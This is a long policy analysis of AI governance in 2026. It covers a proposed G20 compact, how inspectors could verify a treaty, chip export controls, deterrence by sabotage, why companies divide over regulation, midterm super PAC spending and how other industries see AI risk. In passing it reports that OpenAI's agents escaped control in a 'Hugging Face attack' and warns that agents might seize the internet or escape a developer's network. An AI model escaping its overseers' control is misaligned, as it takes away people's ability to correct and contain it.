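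Many governments outside the US, China and Europe have asked for a larger share of AI rather than slower development. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that governance must also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. A treaty that only froze development would leave these countries permanently behind, so they would probably want something in exchange, such as access to approved models. Their consent matters because a developer could move its work to any country outside the agreement.

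### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries to agree that people must always control AI systems. Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on 27–28 November that year. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

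- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The second and third guardrails resemble duties that American states already impose, and governments could check compliance with them now. The first describes a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A treaty that applied the first guardrail literally would bar countries from building more powerful systems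 until somebody found a proof, while one that required only reasonable efforts would leave each country to judge its own.

The compact has no text yet and binds nobody. G20 leaders usually decide by consensus and issue statements without legal force, so Trump could block the compact, or sign it and then ignore it. It may also come too late, because the Manchester summit is 14 months after Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to seize the internet within a year. Burnham wants international work to begin immediately, and the institute will publish proposed standards before the Miami summit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Britain has some expertise to offer. Its institute receives roughly eight times as much funding as its US counterpart, which gets about $10 million a year, Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the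 world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported.

### How inspectors could check an agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the computing used for training, track AI chips and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. Any limit on AI development would need inspection because neither country would take the other's word, and inspectors could combine several methods.

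| Method | What it can show | How a country could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips at the factory and track their sale | How much computing power each country has | Hide older chips, smuggle new ones or make its own |
| Time a chip's reply to a signal | That the chip is within a certain distance | Copy the chip's secret key to a device in a permitted place |
| Watch data centres by satellite and monitor their electricity use | That a large site exists | Spread the work over many small sites |
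| Repeat parts of a training run | Whether the developer's records of it are true | Train the forbidden model elsewhere |
| Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Whether secret research is under way | Choose loyal staff and threaten the rest |

Timing a signal works because nothing travels faster than light. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

greatest possible distance = reply time ÷ 2 × 200,000 km per second.

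If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer without copying the chip's key.

Repeating a whole training run would be too expensive, but inspectors can repeat a sample of it. Suppose a developer divides its records into 1,000 segments and falsifies 20 of them to hide forbidden work. If inspectors repeat 100 segments chosen at random, they have a 90% chance of missing any given false segment. The probability that they miss all 20 is about 0.9^20, or 12%, so they catch the developer about 88% of the time.

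This is a good rate, but it applies only to sites that inspectors know about. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but missed the country's undeclared weapons programme. An AI site would be hard to hide for now, because ten thousand of the 2022 chips described earlier draw about 14 megawatts with their cooling, as much as a small town. But after five years of the efficiency gains described earlier, the same job would need only a few dozen chips, which would run on roughly the power of a fast car charger.

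Checks on hardware also miss research advances and finished models. A researcher can work out a better training method on a laptop, and a trained model fits on a few hard drives. The draft treaty uses legal bans as well as inspection to restrict research, but a research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips.

Inspection is risky because someone who learns enough to verify a training run may learn enough to copy it. The draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information, that the treaty would give up the US technological lead and that it could help authoritarian governments in some ways. It says that accepting these drawbacks is still safer than a race. Governments could reduce the risk of leaks with devices that report whether a run obeyed the limit without revealing how it worked, although both sides would have to trust the devices.

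Governments could start preparing before they agree on any limit. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying compliance. It was responding to the July letter on pacing, signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies. Starting early seems sensible, because reliable verification methods will take time to develop and developing them doesn't slow either country down.

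### Export controls on chips

Export controls are meant to keep China behind without its consent. InfoCom reported that Amodei wants the United States to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop Chinese developers from renting computing power in foreign data centres. He argues that a more secure lead would let American companies develop AI more carefully. A longer lead would also strengthen the US position in negotiations, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

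US policy has been less consistent than this argument requires. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues reported that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If all matched the 2022 chips described earlier, together they could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three days. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Chinese developers had also been using American chips abroad, so on 16 November the department restricted shipments to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies.

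In his November essay, Amodei supported three bills, and OpenAI backed them too, according to The Business Times. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, another would restrict the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and the third would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Lawmakers wanted to add them to the annual defence bill. Under a revised version of one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the ban would have no end date, and China could neither buy the most advanced chips nor use them remotely. Scissors and Wong (2026) wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington could not claim to want to win the race while knowingly protecting loopholes for China.

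The main objection to controls is that they push China to make its own chips, which the United States could neither withhold nor easily count. *The Jensen Huang Panic* argued that allowing Chinese developers into foreign data centres had drawn business away from Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this objection, but that does not make it wrong. Controls also invite retaliation. When the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China responded with controls on rare earths. One analyst told CNA that the bill on chipmaking equipment was likely to be a "red line" for Beijing.

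The same column cited a Reuters report that tighter controls were slowing Chinese progress within weeks, so the controls may well work for a few years. But they don't prevent an American company from losing control of its own model. They reduce existential risk only if American developers use the extra time for safety, which an export ban does not require. Controls could also help bring about a treaty, because the United States could offer to relax them if China accepted inspections. Congress would need to leave room for such an offer, and a permanent ban might rule it out.

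### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, proposed that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each country would hold back from building a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, knowing that its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

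In advice to the US government, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) listed the strategy's two other parts as nonproliferation, which includes export controls and location checks on chips, and competitiveness. Deterrence has the advantage of needing neither a treaty nor trust, because countries already spy on one another's laboratories and data centres are large, fragile targets.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading, though. A country with nuclear weapons threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. A country following this strategy would have to strike first, on the basis of its guess about what a rival's computers were doing. Suppose that in any year there is a 2% chance that a rival secretly starts a dash for dominance. Spies would detect a real dash 90% of the time, but in a year without one they would still have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. These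 figures are invented, but the result is typical of rare events:

share of alarms that are real = (0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

Nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false, so a government that acted on all of them would mostly attack countries that had done nothing unusual. If it waited for certainty, it might act too late. The danger would increase if training moved to many small sites, because a strike could then miss part of the project.

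The threat also deters only deliberate bids for power. A company that loses control of a model by accident may not know it is doing anything a rival would want to stop. Inspections would reduce false alarms. If they cut the yearly rate from 5% to 0.5%, about 79% of the alarms in the example would be real. But countries would then have to admit inspectors, which is the hardest part of the agreement that deterrence was supposed to replace.

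## Why developers, chip makers, open-model firms and investors divide

The same rule can cost one AI supplier a great deal and another almost nothing. A company's position depends partly on whether it pays for the rule, whether it gains when the rule restrains rivals, whether it is liable if a model does harm, and what evidence its own staff see. If companies acted only on self-interest, their financial interests would be enough to predict their positions. The evidence staff see also matters because they may know of dangers that outsiders cannot check.

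| Supplier | Cost of a safety rule | Gain when rivals are restrained | Liability if a model does harm | Evidence the staff see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | They pay directly | Large if the rule also binds cheaper rivals | High | Unreleased models and their failures |
| Nvidia | Nothing for an audit, a lot for a slowdown | Little, since AI developers are customers | Low | Orders for chips, not tests of unreleased models |
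| Open-weight developers | They pay, and may have to withhold a model | Large if the rule restrains only closed models | High, since they cannot recall copies | Their own models, but little of what users do with them |
| Cloud providers | Lost sales if customers train less | Depends on which developers they partly own | Usually lower than the developer's | Customers' use of computing |
| Start-ups | Usually nothing directly | Small | One large claim could ruin them | Mostly released models |
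| Venture investors | Lower value of their start-ups | Depends on what they own | At most what they invested | Company accounts, rarely model tests |

### Revenue and exposure

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. But Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, which is about a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

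A long delay to new models would hurt Anthropic, because more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company told investors that its safety precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. A law that bound every developer would remove that disadvantage, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer one to slowing down alone.

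Nvidia could lose a great deal of money from a slowdown in AI development, but audits of other companies' models would cost it nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported that data centres supplied about 93% of that quarterly revenue. A 10% fall in data-centre sales would cost Nvidia nearly $11 billion a quarter, and it has committed $390 billion to suppliers. Given these figures, we would expect Nvidia to oppose a pause and be indifferent to disclosure laws. Yet it opposed new regulation in general, perhaps because it expects mild rules to lead to strict ones.

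Cloud providers have more protection. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for computing "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A six-week delay in training does not reduce those bills, though a pause of several years might leave Anthropic unable to pay them. But Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, so they would also lose money if a rule held it back.

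Such ties make it hard to tell which companies are rivals. Google competes with Anthropic, rents it computers, resells its models and owns part of it. Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, expects Anthropic to pay it about $3.1 billion a month for computing starting in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Nvidia was among six companies that together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, so it owns part of a company that lobbies for rules Nvidia opposes.

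Competition from open-weight developers could force frontier developers to lower their prices. Moonshot offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Yeni Şafak reported. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of all text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending there. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore profit from a law that kept open models off the market. They would profit less if the law stopped Meta from releasing open models but left Moonshot's available from China.

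Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article in the conservative outlet Townhall, so it can easily afford to comply. Its difficulty, as with SB 1047, is liability for open models it can no longer withdraw. Mistral also releases open models but is much smaller, so it has more reason to complain about the cost of paperwork.

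### The argument that safety rules protect large companies

David Sacks, a venture investor who was Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his science and technology council, has made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture. In October 2025 he said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a partisan repost, quotes him as saying earlier, in May 2025, that superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry, but that people were exaggerating it far beyond the evidence.

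His economic argument is that audits, reports and tests are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A large developer with one family of models can spread them over billions of dollars in sales. According to his comments in an Axios report that Ya Libnan reprinted, small companies and those that make many custom models for business customers cannot. Suppose complying with a rule costs $5 million a year for each model. The companies below are invented.

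| Company | Annual revenue | Models | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $40 billion | 4 | $20 million | 0.05% |
| Medium-sized developer | $600 million | 2 | $10 million | 1.7% |
| Start-up | $50 million | 1 | $5 million | 10% |
| Maker of custom models | $50 million | 40 | $200 million | 400% |

The rule would barely affect the large developer, but it would force the maker of custom models to close. A large developer could support an expensive rule because it would hurt smaller competitors more. One precedent is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines and, Townhall notes, never approved a new long-distance carrier in its 40 years.

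Some venture investors say officials have already proposed such an arrangement for AI. According to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz said Biden administration officials told his firm in meetings not to fund AI start-ups, because two or three big companies would work closely with the government. This is Andreessen's own account, but it helps explain why investors might distrust even a modest rule.

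### Whether the thresholds answer the argument

The fixed-cost argument holds for a rule with no exemptions, but the frontier safety laws passed so far have large ones. California, New York and Illinois apply their most extensive duties only to developers above both the $500 million revenue threshold and the 10^26 computing threshold. If only the two larger companies in the example had trained models above the computing threshold, the start-up and the maker of custom models would pay nothing.

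Few companies come near these limits. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), hundreds of AI start-ups had raised at least $100 million by May 2026, but only five companies had been able to spend the billions needed to develop a cutting-edge model. Spending $5 million on compliance would add 0.25% to the cost of a $2 billion model. Computing costs are therefore a far greater barrier to new companies than compliance costs.

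Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly replied to Sacks that simple rules with thresholds could protect start-ups. The Decoder noted that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly before it passed. The law exempts nearly all of Anthropic's small competitors, so a company that wanted to burden them would have had little reason to support it.

Embedded evaluators could be much more expensive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If so, Anthropic is paying $200 million a year, about 0.6% of its revenue over the 12 months to September 2026. The same amount would be 40% of revenue for a company that earned $500 million a year. The Frontier Act would require continuous outside assessment only of developers in its highest tier, which starts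 at $5 billion in revenue over three years. At the same price, a developer just inside that tier would pay up to 12% of its revenue. Amodei wants every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, though a smaller developer should need fewer of them.

Sacks's better argument is about waiting. He called one proposal for testing and approving models before release a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Suppose a start-up has $1 billion in cash, spends $100 million a month and has nothing to sell until a regulator approves its first model. A three-month wait would use 30% of its money. Anthropic could sell its older models while it waited, and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. So a delay could favour large developers even if the test itself were free.

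Neither SB 53 nor the similar laws in New York and Illinois creates such a queue. Requiring prior approval would create one, and would give a regulator the same power that the Civil Aeronautics Board had over new airlines. It is also one of the few measures that could stop a dangerous model before its release, so a government that wants this protection has to accept a greater risk of capture. The government could limit that risk by setting deadlines for decisions and letting applicants appeal.

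### Indirect effects on open and custom models

Exempting small companies from safety rules does not fully protect them, because many build on models made by large ones. Suppose a hospital software company adapts an open-weight model to summarise patient records. The company has no duties under the three state laws. But if the model's developer withholds the next version because it fears liability, the company must keep using the old one or pay for a closed model.

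The size of this effect depends on the rule. A developer required to publish test results can still release its model openly. Liability for what others do with the model discourages open release much more, as Meta argued during the dispute over SB 1047. The Sanders–Casar ban would go furthest, because its computing limit could fall each year and it would apply to anyone who possessed a forbidden system. But its sponsors are among the industry's fiercest critics, so the bill is poor evidence that large developers are writing the rules for their own benefit.

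The Axios report in Ya Libnan noted that safety advocates answer that small and customised models can be dangerous too, especially open-weight ones. This is a problem for anyone who relies on thresholds to answer Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Exempting more small models weakens that charge, but the law may then miss more models that are dangerous. Legislators could reduce the conflict by requiring tests of the few models that many others are built on and exempting ordinary adaptations.

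Townhall prefers liability, which has the advantage of growing with the harm a product does, so a company with few users would pay less than the fixed cost of an audit. But a start-up worth $50 million cannot pay for a disaster that costs billions, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it least when the risk is existential.

Sacks also suspects that large developers want federal approval to replace product liability, according to his 13 September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Anthropic's record does not fit this suspicion well, because it accepted new liability under the amended SB 1047, and Amodei's November proposal would leave companies liable even when they had met every requirement.

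### Altman's changes of position

OpenAI has been a frontier developer throughout the debate, but Altman's views on regulation have changed twice, according to The New York Times. The table gives possible explanations, and Altman has not confirmed the commercial ones.

| Date | Altman's position | Possible commercial reason | Possible reason from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Told the Senate he favoured regulating powerful models | OpenAI was ahead, and licences would have slowed its followers | He expected later models to be more dangerous |
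| Mid-2025 | Said major advances would be gradual and manageable | OpenAI faced strong rivals and a government hostile to rules | More capable models had not caused a catastrophe |
| September 2026 | Supported a slower pace | The Hugging Face attack exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and lost trust | The attack showed that its agents could escape control |

OpenAI's lobbying changed in the same direction, though not always at the same time. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to override state laws. After SB 53 passed that September, OpenAI said only that it could "live with" the law. A year later, it was asking for mandatory national safety requirements and also supporting state laws, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

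Self-interest can explain each of these positions, but only with a different commercial reason each time. Nobody could have predicted the changes just from knowing that OpenAI trained frontier models. Altman changed his mind in 2026 after the attack, a known event at his own company, so it is more plausible than it was in 2023 that evidence changed his position. But the attack also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to be careful, and the timing doesn't show whether that or the evidence mattered more. Altman said that monitoring and similar measures had "significant costs" but were worth it.

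Anthropic and OpenAI sell much the same products and face similar costs and liabilities, yet they have disagreed on policy, so a company's type of business does not determine its position. Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended SB 1047, while OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic also opposed a moratorium on state laws two months after OpenAI had asked for those laws to be overridden. The four questions better predict the positions of Nvidia, Meta and venture investors, who mostly took the side that their finances suggest. They are least accurate for the companies with the greatest influence over frontier models.

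### Delayed models and dissenting employees

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model for at least six weeks is hard to explain by commercial interest alone, since the company depends heavily on new models. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The November delay proved him wrong about slowing down, though it may last only six weeks.

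Sacks's answer to such cases is that caution is good business. He wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers wanted reliable models. This may well be true of ordinary faults, but then it's hard to see why he also regards the companies' requests for regulation as a bid to escape competition. If the market already rewards caution, they would gain less from forcing it on their rivals.

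Employees also have financial reasons to favour rapid growth. Anthropic's IPO was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Yet Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

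These employees see things that outsiders don't. Sacks himself told Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Still, the report is not a survey, and people who already feared AI may have been more likely to join a company that talks about safety. Their warnings would be more persuasive if outside evaluators saw the same models and reached the same conclusion.

Some disputes between staff and managers have become public. Staff objections helped persuade OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to withdraw a planned $25 million donation to a political group that opposed strict AI rules. In October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. That alone does not show that it fired them for their views, but employees who fear dismissal may keep quiet about risks. This is one reason legislators have included whistleblower protections in AI laws.

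### What the evidence shows about motives

It is easier to show that a company would benefit from a rule than to show that it wants the rule for that reason. Critics point out that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two early investors in Anthropic, also finance AI safety groups. The American Conservative adds that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are a good reason to want evaluators with no connection to the companies they assess, but they are weak evidence of motive, because someone who sincerely feared AI might fund both safety research and a developer that promised to be careful.

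The prospectus doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies have a legal reason to list anything that might go wrong. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played the danger down in the document and mentioned existential risk only briefly. That would be odd both for a company that exaggerates the danger to attract money and for one that thinks the danger is urgent.

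Technology journalist Reed Albergotti wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". He based this on his experience of corporate spin, which has some value as evidence but which nobody else can check. A company's support for a specific bill that would burden it more than its rivals would be better evidence. Anthropic's leaked draft bill did not meet that standard, because critics found it weaker than the company's earlier proposals.

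Like Anthropic, Sacks has interests at stake, as a longtime investor in technology companies. Those interests do not refute his point about fixed costs or Anthropic's warnings about loss of control. Each claim needs to be checked against the text of a bill or the behaviour of a model.

### The industry's rival committees in the 2026 elections

Wealthy people and companies in the AI industry funded both sides of the regulation debate in the 2026 midterm elections. They gave mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money directly to candidates. The spending and results below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. The fundraising totals come from election records in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

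| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A national framework with light rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main backers | Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Brockman | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
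| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that Meta set up a separate super PAC, partly to fight state AI laws. All these sums were small compared with the $166 million spent by the cryptocurrency industry's committee or the more than $445 million Musk spent on the election. They were also small for the donors. Anthropic's $40 million or so equaled about five hours of its third-quarter revenue, so the gift is weak evidence of how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

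The most expensive direct contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost. The attack on Bores drew safety advocates into the campaign, and after the race OpenAI's staff objected to Brockman's next donation.

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is misleading because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. It did badly in some of the contests where its money might have mattered. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), committees linked to the group spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Public First's successful candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel,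 who sponsored an AI law in Colorado.

Neither side's results are a reliable measure of voters' views on AI policy, because the economy and Trump's unpopularity also hurt Republicans and some of the advertisements did not mention AI. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but then largely withdrew. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to an analysis by The Intercept described in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

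Leading the Future's spending did not guarantee candidates' loyalty. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the main beneficiaries of its spending on House races, called for federal guardrails. But the group can get much of what it wants without a majority in Congress. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block a bill, and Republicans will hold 44 seats from January.

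## How manufacturers, banks, hospitals, insurers and unions see the risk

Companies that use AI far outnumber those that build it, but there is much less evidence of what their managers think about existential risk. The few polls suggest that many executives accept the possibility of extinction without worrying about it much. Their industries' requests to governments mostly concern more immediate problems, such as duplicate rules, cyberattacks, jobs and lawsuits.

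### Polls of executives

Gartner's *CIOs and AI fears* describes a poll of 114 chief information officers, the executives who run their companies' computer systems. Gartner gives no date, but one question quotes the *Statement on AI Risk*, which was published in May 2023, so the poll took place after that. Of the respondents, 67% agreed completely or somewhat that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 20% disagreed. Asked about their own concern, 72% felt only slight or moderate concern about an existential threat and 19% felt none, leaving about 9% who were more worried. Nine in ten had some worry about losing control of AI, but half of all respondents were only slightly worried. Most (69%) expected AI to do humanity more good than harm.

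These answers are compatible. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and an executive loses nothing by agreeing with a one-sentence statement. Gartner's definition of an existential threat also included anything that would limit the potential of intelligent life, so not everyone who was concerned had extinction in mind. The sample was also small enough that, even if Gartner had chosen it at random, the 67% could be wrong by about nine percentage points either way.

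An older poll made more headlines. In June 2023, two weeks after the *Statement on AI Risk*, Yale University surveyed 119 chief executives at its CEO Summit, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Fortune (2023) reported that 34% thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity within ten years and 8% within five, while 58% said this could never happen. Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* quotes Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, the Yale professor behind the survey, calling the results "pretty dark and alarming". But an executive who saw a one-in-a-million chance could honestly have agreed that AI had the "potential". The three answers also add up to 100%, so the results don't account for anyone who thought the danger was more than ten years away.

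The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks more than 30 risks by severity, based on a survey of over 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and elsewhere. Respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten. This category covers any bad outcome from AI, so its high ten-year rank does not show that respondents feared extinction. The different types of respondent mostly agreed. All saw misinformation and economic conflict between states as key risks for the next two years, and environmental risks as the main ones for the next decade. Business and government respondents were also especially worried about a recession.

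None of these polls shows whether bankers worry more than hospital managers. The Forum treats the private sector as one group, and Gartner and Yale surveyed too few people to compare industries. Yale's and the Forum's polls also came before the Hugging Face attack, and there is no good evidence yet on whether it changed minds outside the AI industry.

In a poll by the non-profit Just Capital, reported by Quartz, 93% of corporate leaders thought AI would be good for society overall, compared with 58% of the public. Most executives planned to spend 1–5% of their AI budgets on safety, while investors and the public wanted more than 5%.

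### How experts rate 14 industries

The 272 experts in the MIT study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated how vulnerable 14 industries were to each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

| Industry | Typical rating | Risks that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4–5 | Disinformation, loss of privacy |
| National security | 4–5 | Dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks |
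| Finance and insurance | Similarly high | Fraud, security weaknesses, system failures |
| Health care | 4 | Loss of privacy, discrimination, excessive reliance on AI |
| Agriculture and manufacturing; hotels and restaurants; arts | 2–3 | Discrimination, lost jobs |

These are the views of AI specialists, not of people who work in the industries. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say the bank did not influence the results. The ratings also mostly reflect ordinary harm, since extinction would affect every industry equally badly. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (September 2026) compares the ratings with its own findings on federal rules, looking for industries where the rules fall short of the danger experts see.

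In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged AI's users and the public the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave developers and governments the main responsibility for preventing harm. They thought a business using a model would usually act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst outcomes. A hospital can check an AI system's advice about a patient, for example, but not whether the underlying model would help somebody make a pathogen.

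### Manufacturers and hospitals

Manufacturers and hospitals already answer to safety regulators, and they worry mainly about having to prove the same thing twice. Siemens complained in 2025 about overlapping European rules. In its 2024 report *Working Smarter*, the National Association of Manufacturers, a US trade body, asked for rules that fit the risk of each use and take account of existing law. The American Hospital Association urged the White House science office in October 2025 to build on existing policies and avoid redundant ones.

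A hospital in the United States might buy software to detect strokes on brain scans. The Food and Drug Administration reviews such software as a medical device, and privacy law protects the patients' data. If a state also required an AI audit, the auditor might test again for missed strokes. The hospital would pay for both checks, and patients might gain little from the second.

This is a good objection to a new law on medical software but, like the complaints of Europe's machine makers, not to a law on frontier models. A hospital could oppose double regulation of its scanners and still support outside audits of Anthropic and OpenAI.

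Many advisers tell companies to concentrate on ordinary failures, much like the critics who want governments to put present harms first. Kimberly Nevala of the software company SAS argued in TechTarget's *AI existential risk* that tackling existential risk starts with the dangers of systems already in use. A company that learns to monitor an AI agent and switch it off can gain experience that would be useful with a more dangerous one.

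### Banks and utilities

Banks have more reason than manufacturers to worry about what frontier models can do, because attackers can use AI against a bank that has never bought any. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, warned shareholders in 2024 that criminals were using AI to try to get into companies' systems. In May 2026 the International Monetary Fund called AI-driven cyberattacks a threat to financial stability, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

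Defenders also have less time than they used to. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that attackers took more than two years on average to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw in 2018, but only about 10 hours in 2026. A bank that tests each repair for three days before installing it would be exposed for most of that time. Electric utilities have a similar problem because they can't always shut down old control equipment to repair it, and a successful attack may cut off power to hospitals and water pumps.

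This exposure gives banks and utilities a reason to support tests of models' hacking abilities, secure storage of models and quick incident reports. The same measures would help prevent loss of control, because a model that can hack a bank may also be able to escape its developer's network. But banks want the best models to find weaknesses in their own systems. A pause could deny them better defences while criminals kept using models they had already downloaded. The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a government order can also take away a tool that defenders rely on.

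### Unions and creative workers

Unions put jobs, pay and control over work first. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, published principles on AI that covered collective bargaining, training, copyright and limits on harmful uses of AI at work, but had no heading on extinction. In April 2024 nurses in California demonstrated against hospitals' use of AI that the nurses considered untested, because they feared it would override their judgement about patients. Their concern was that ordinary failures could harm individual patients.

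Creative workers have won specific protections. After a five-month strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars film studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating AI-generated text as a writer's work. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of performers. The MIT experts still rated the arts among the less vulnerable industries. They may have expected the arts to use less AI than other industries, or the industry's average may hide a group whose livelihood is in danger.

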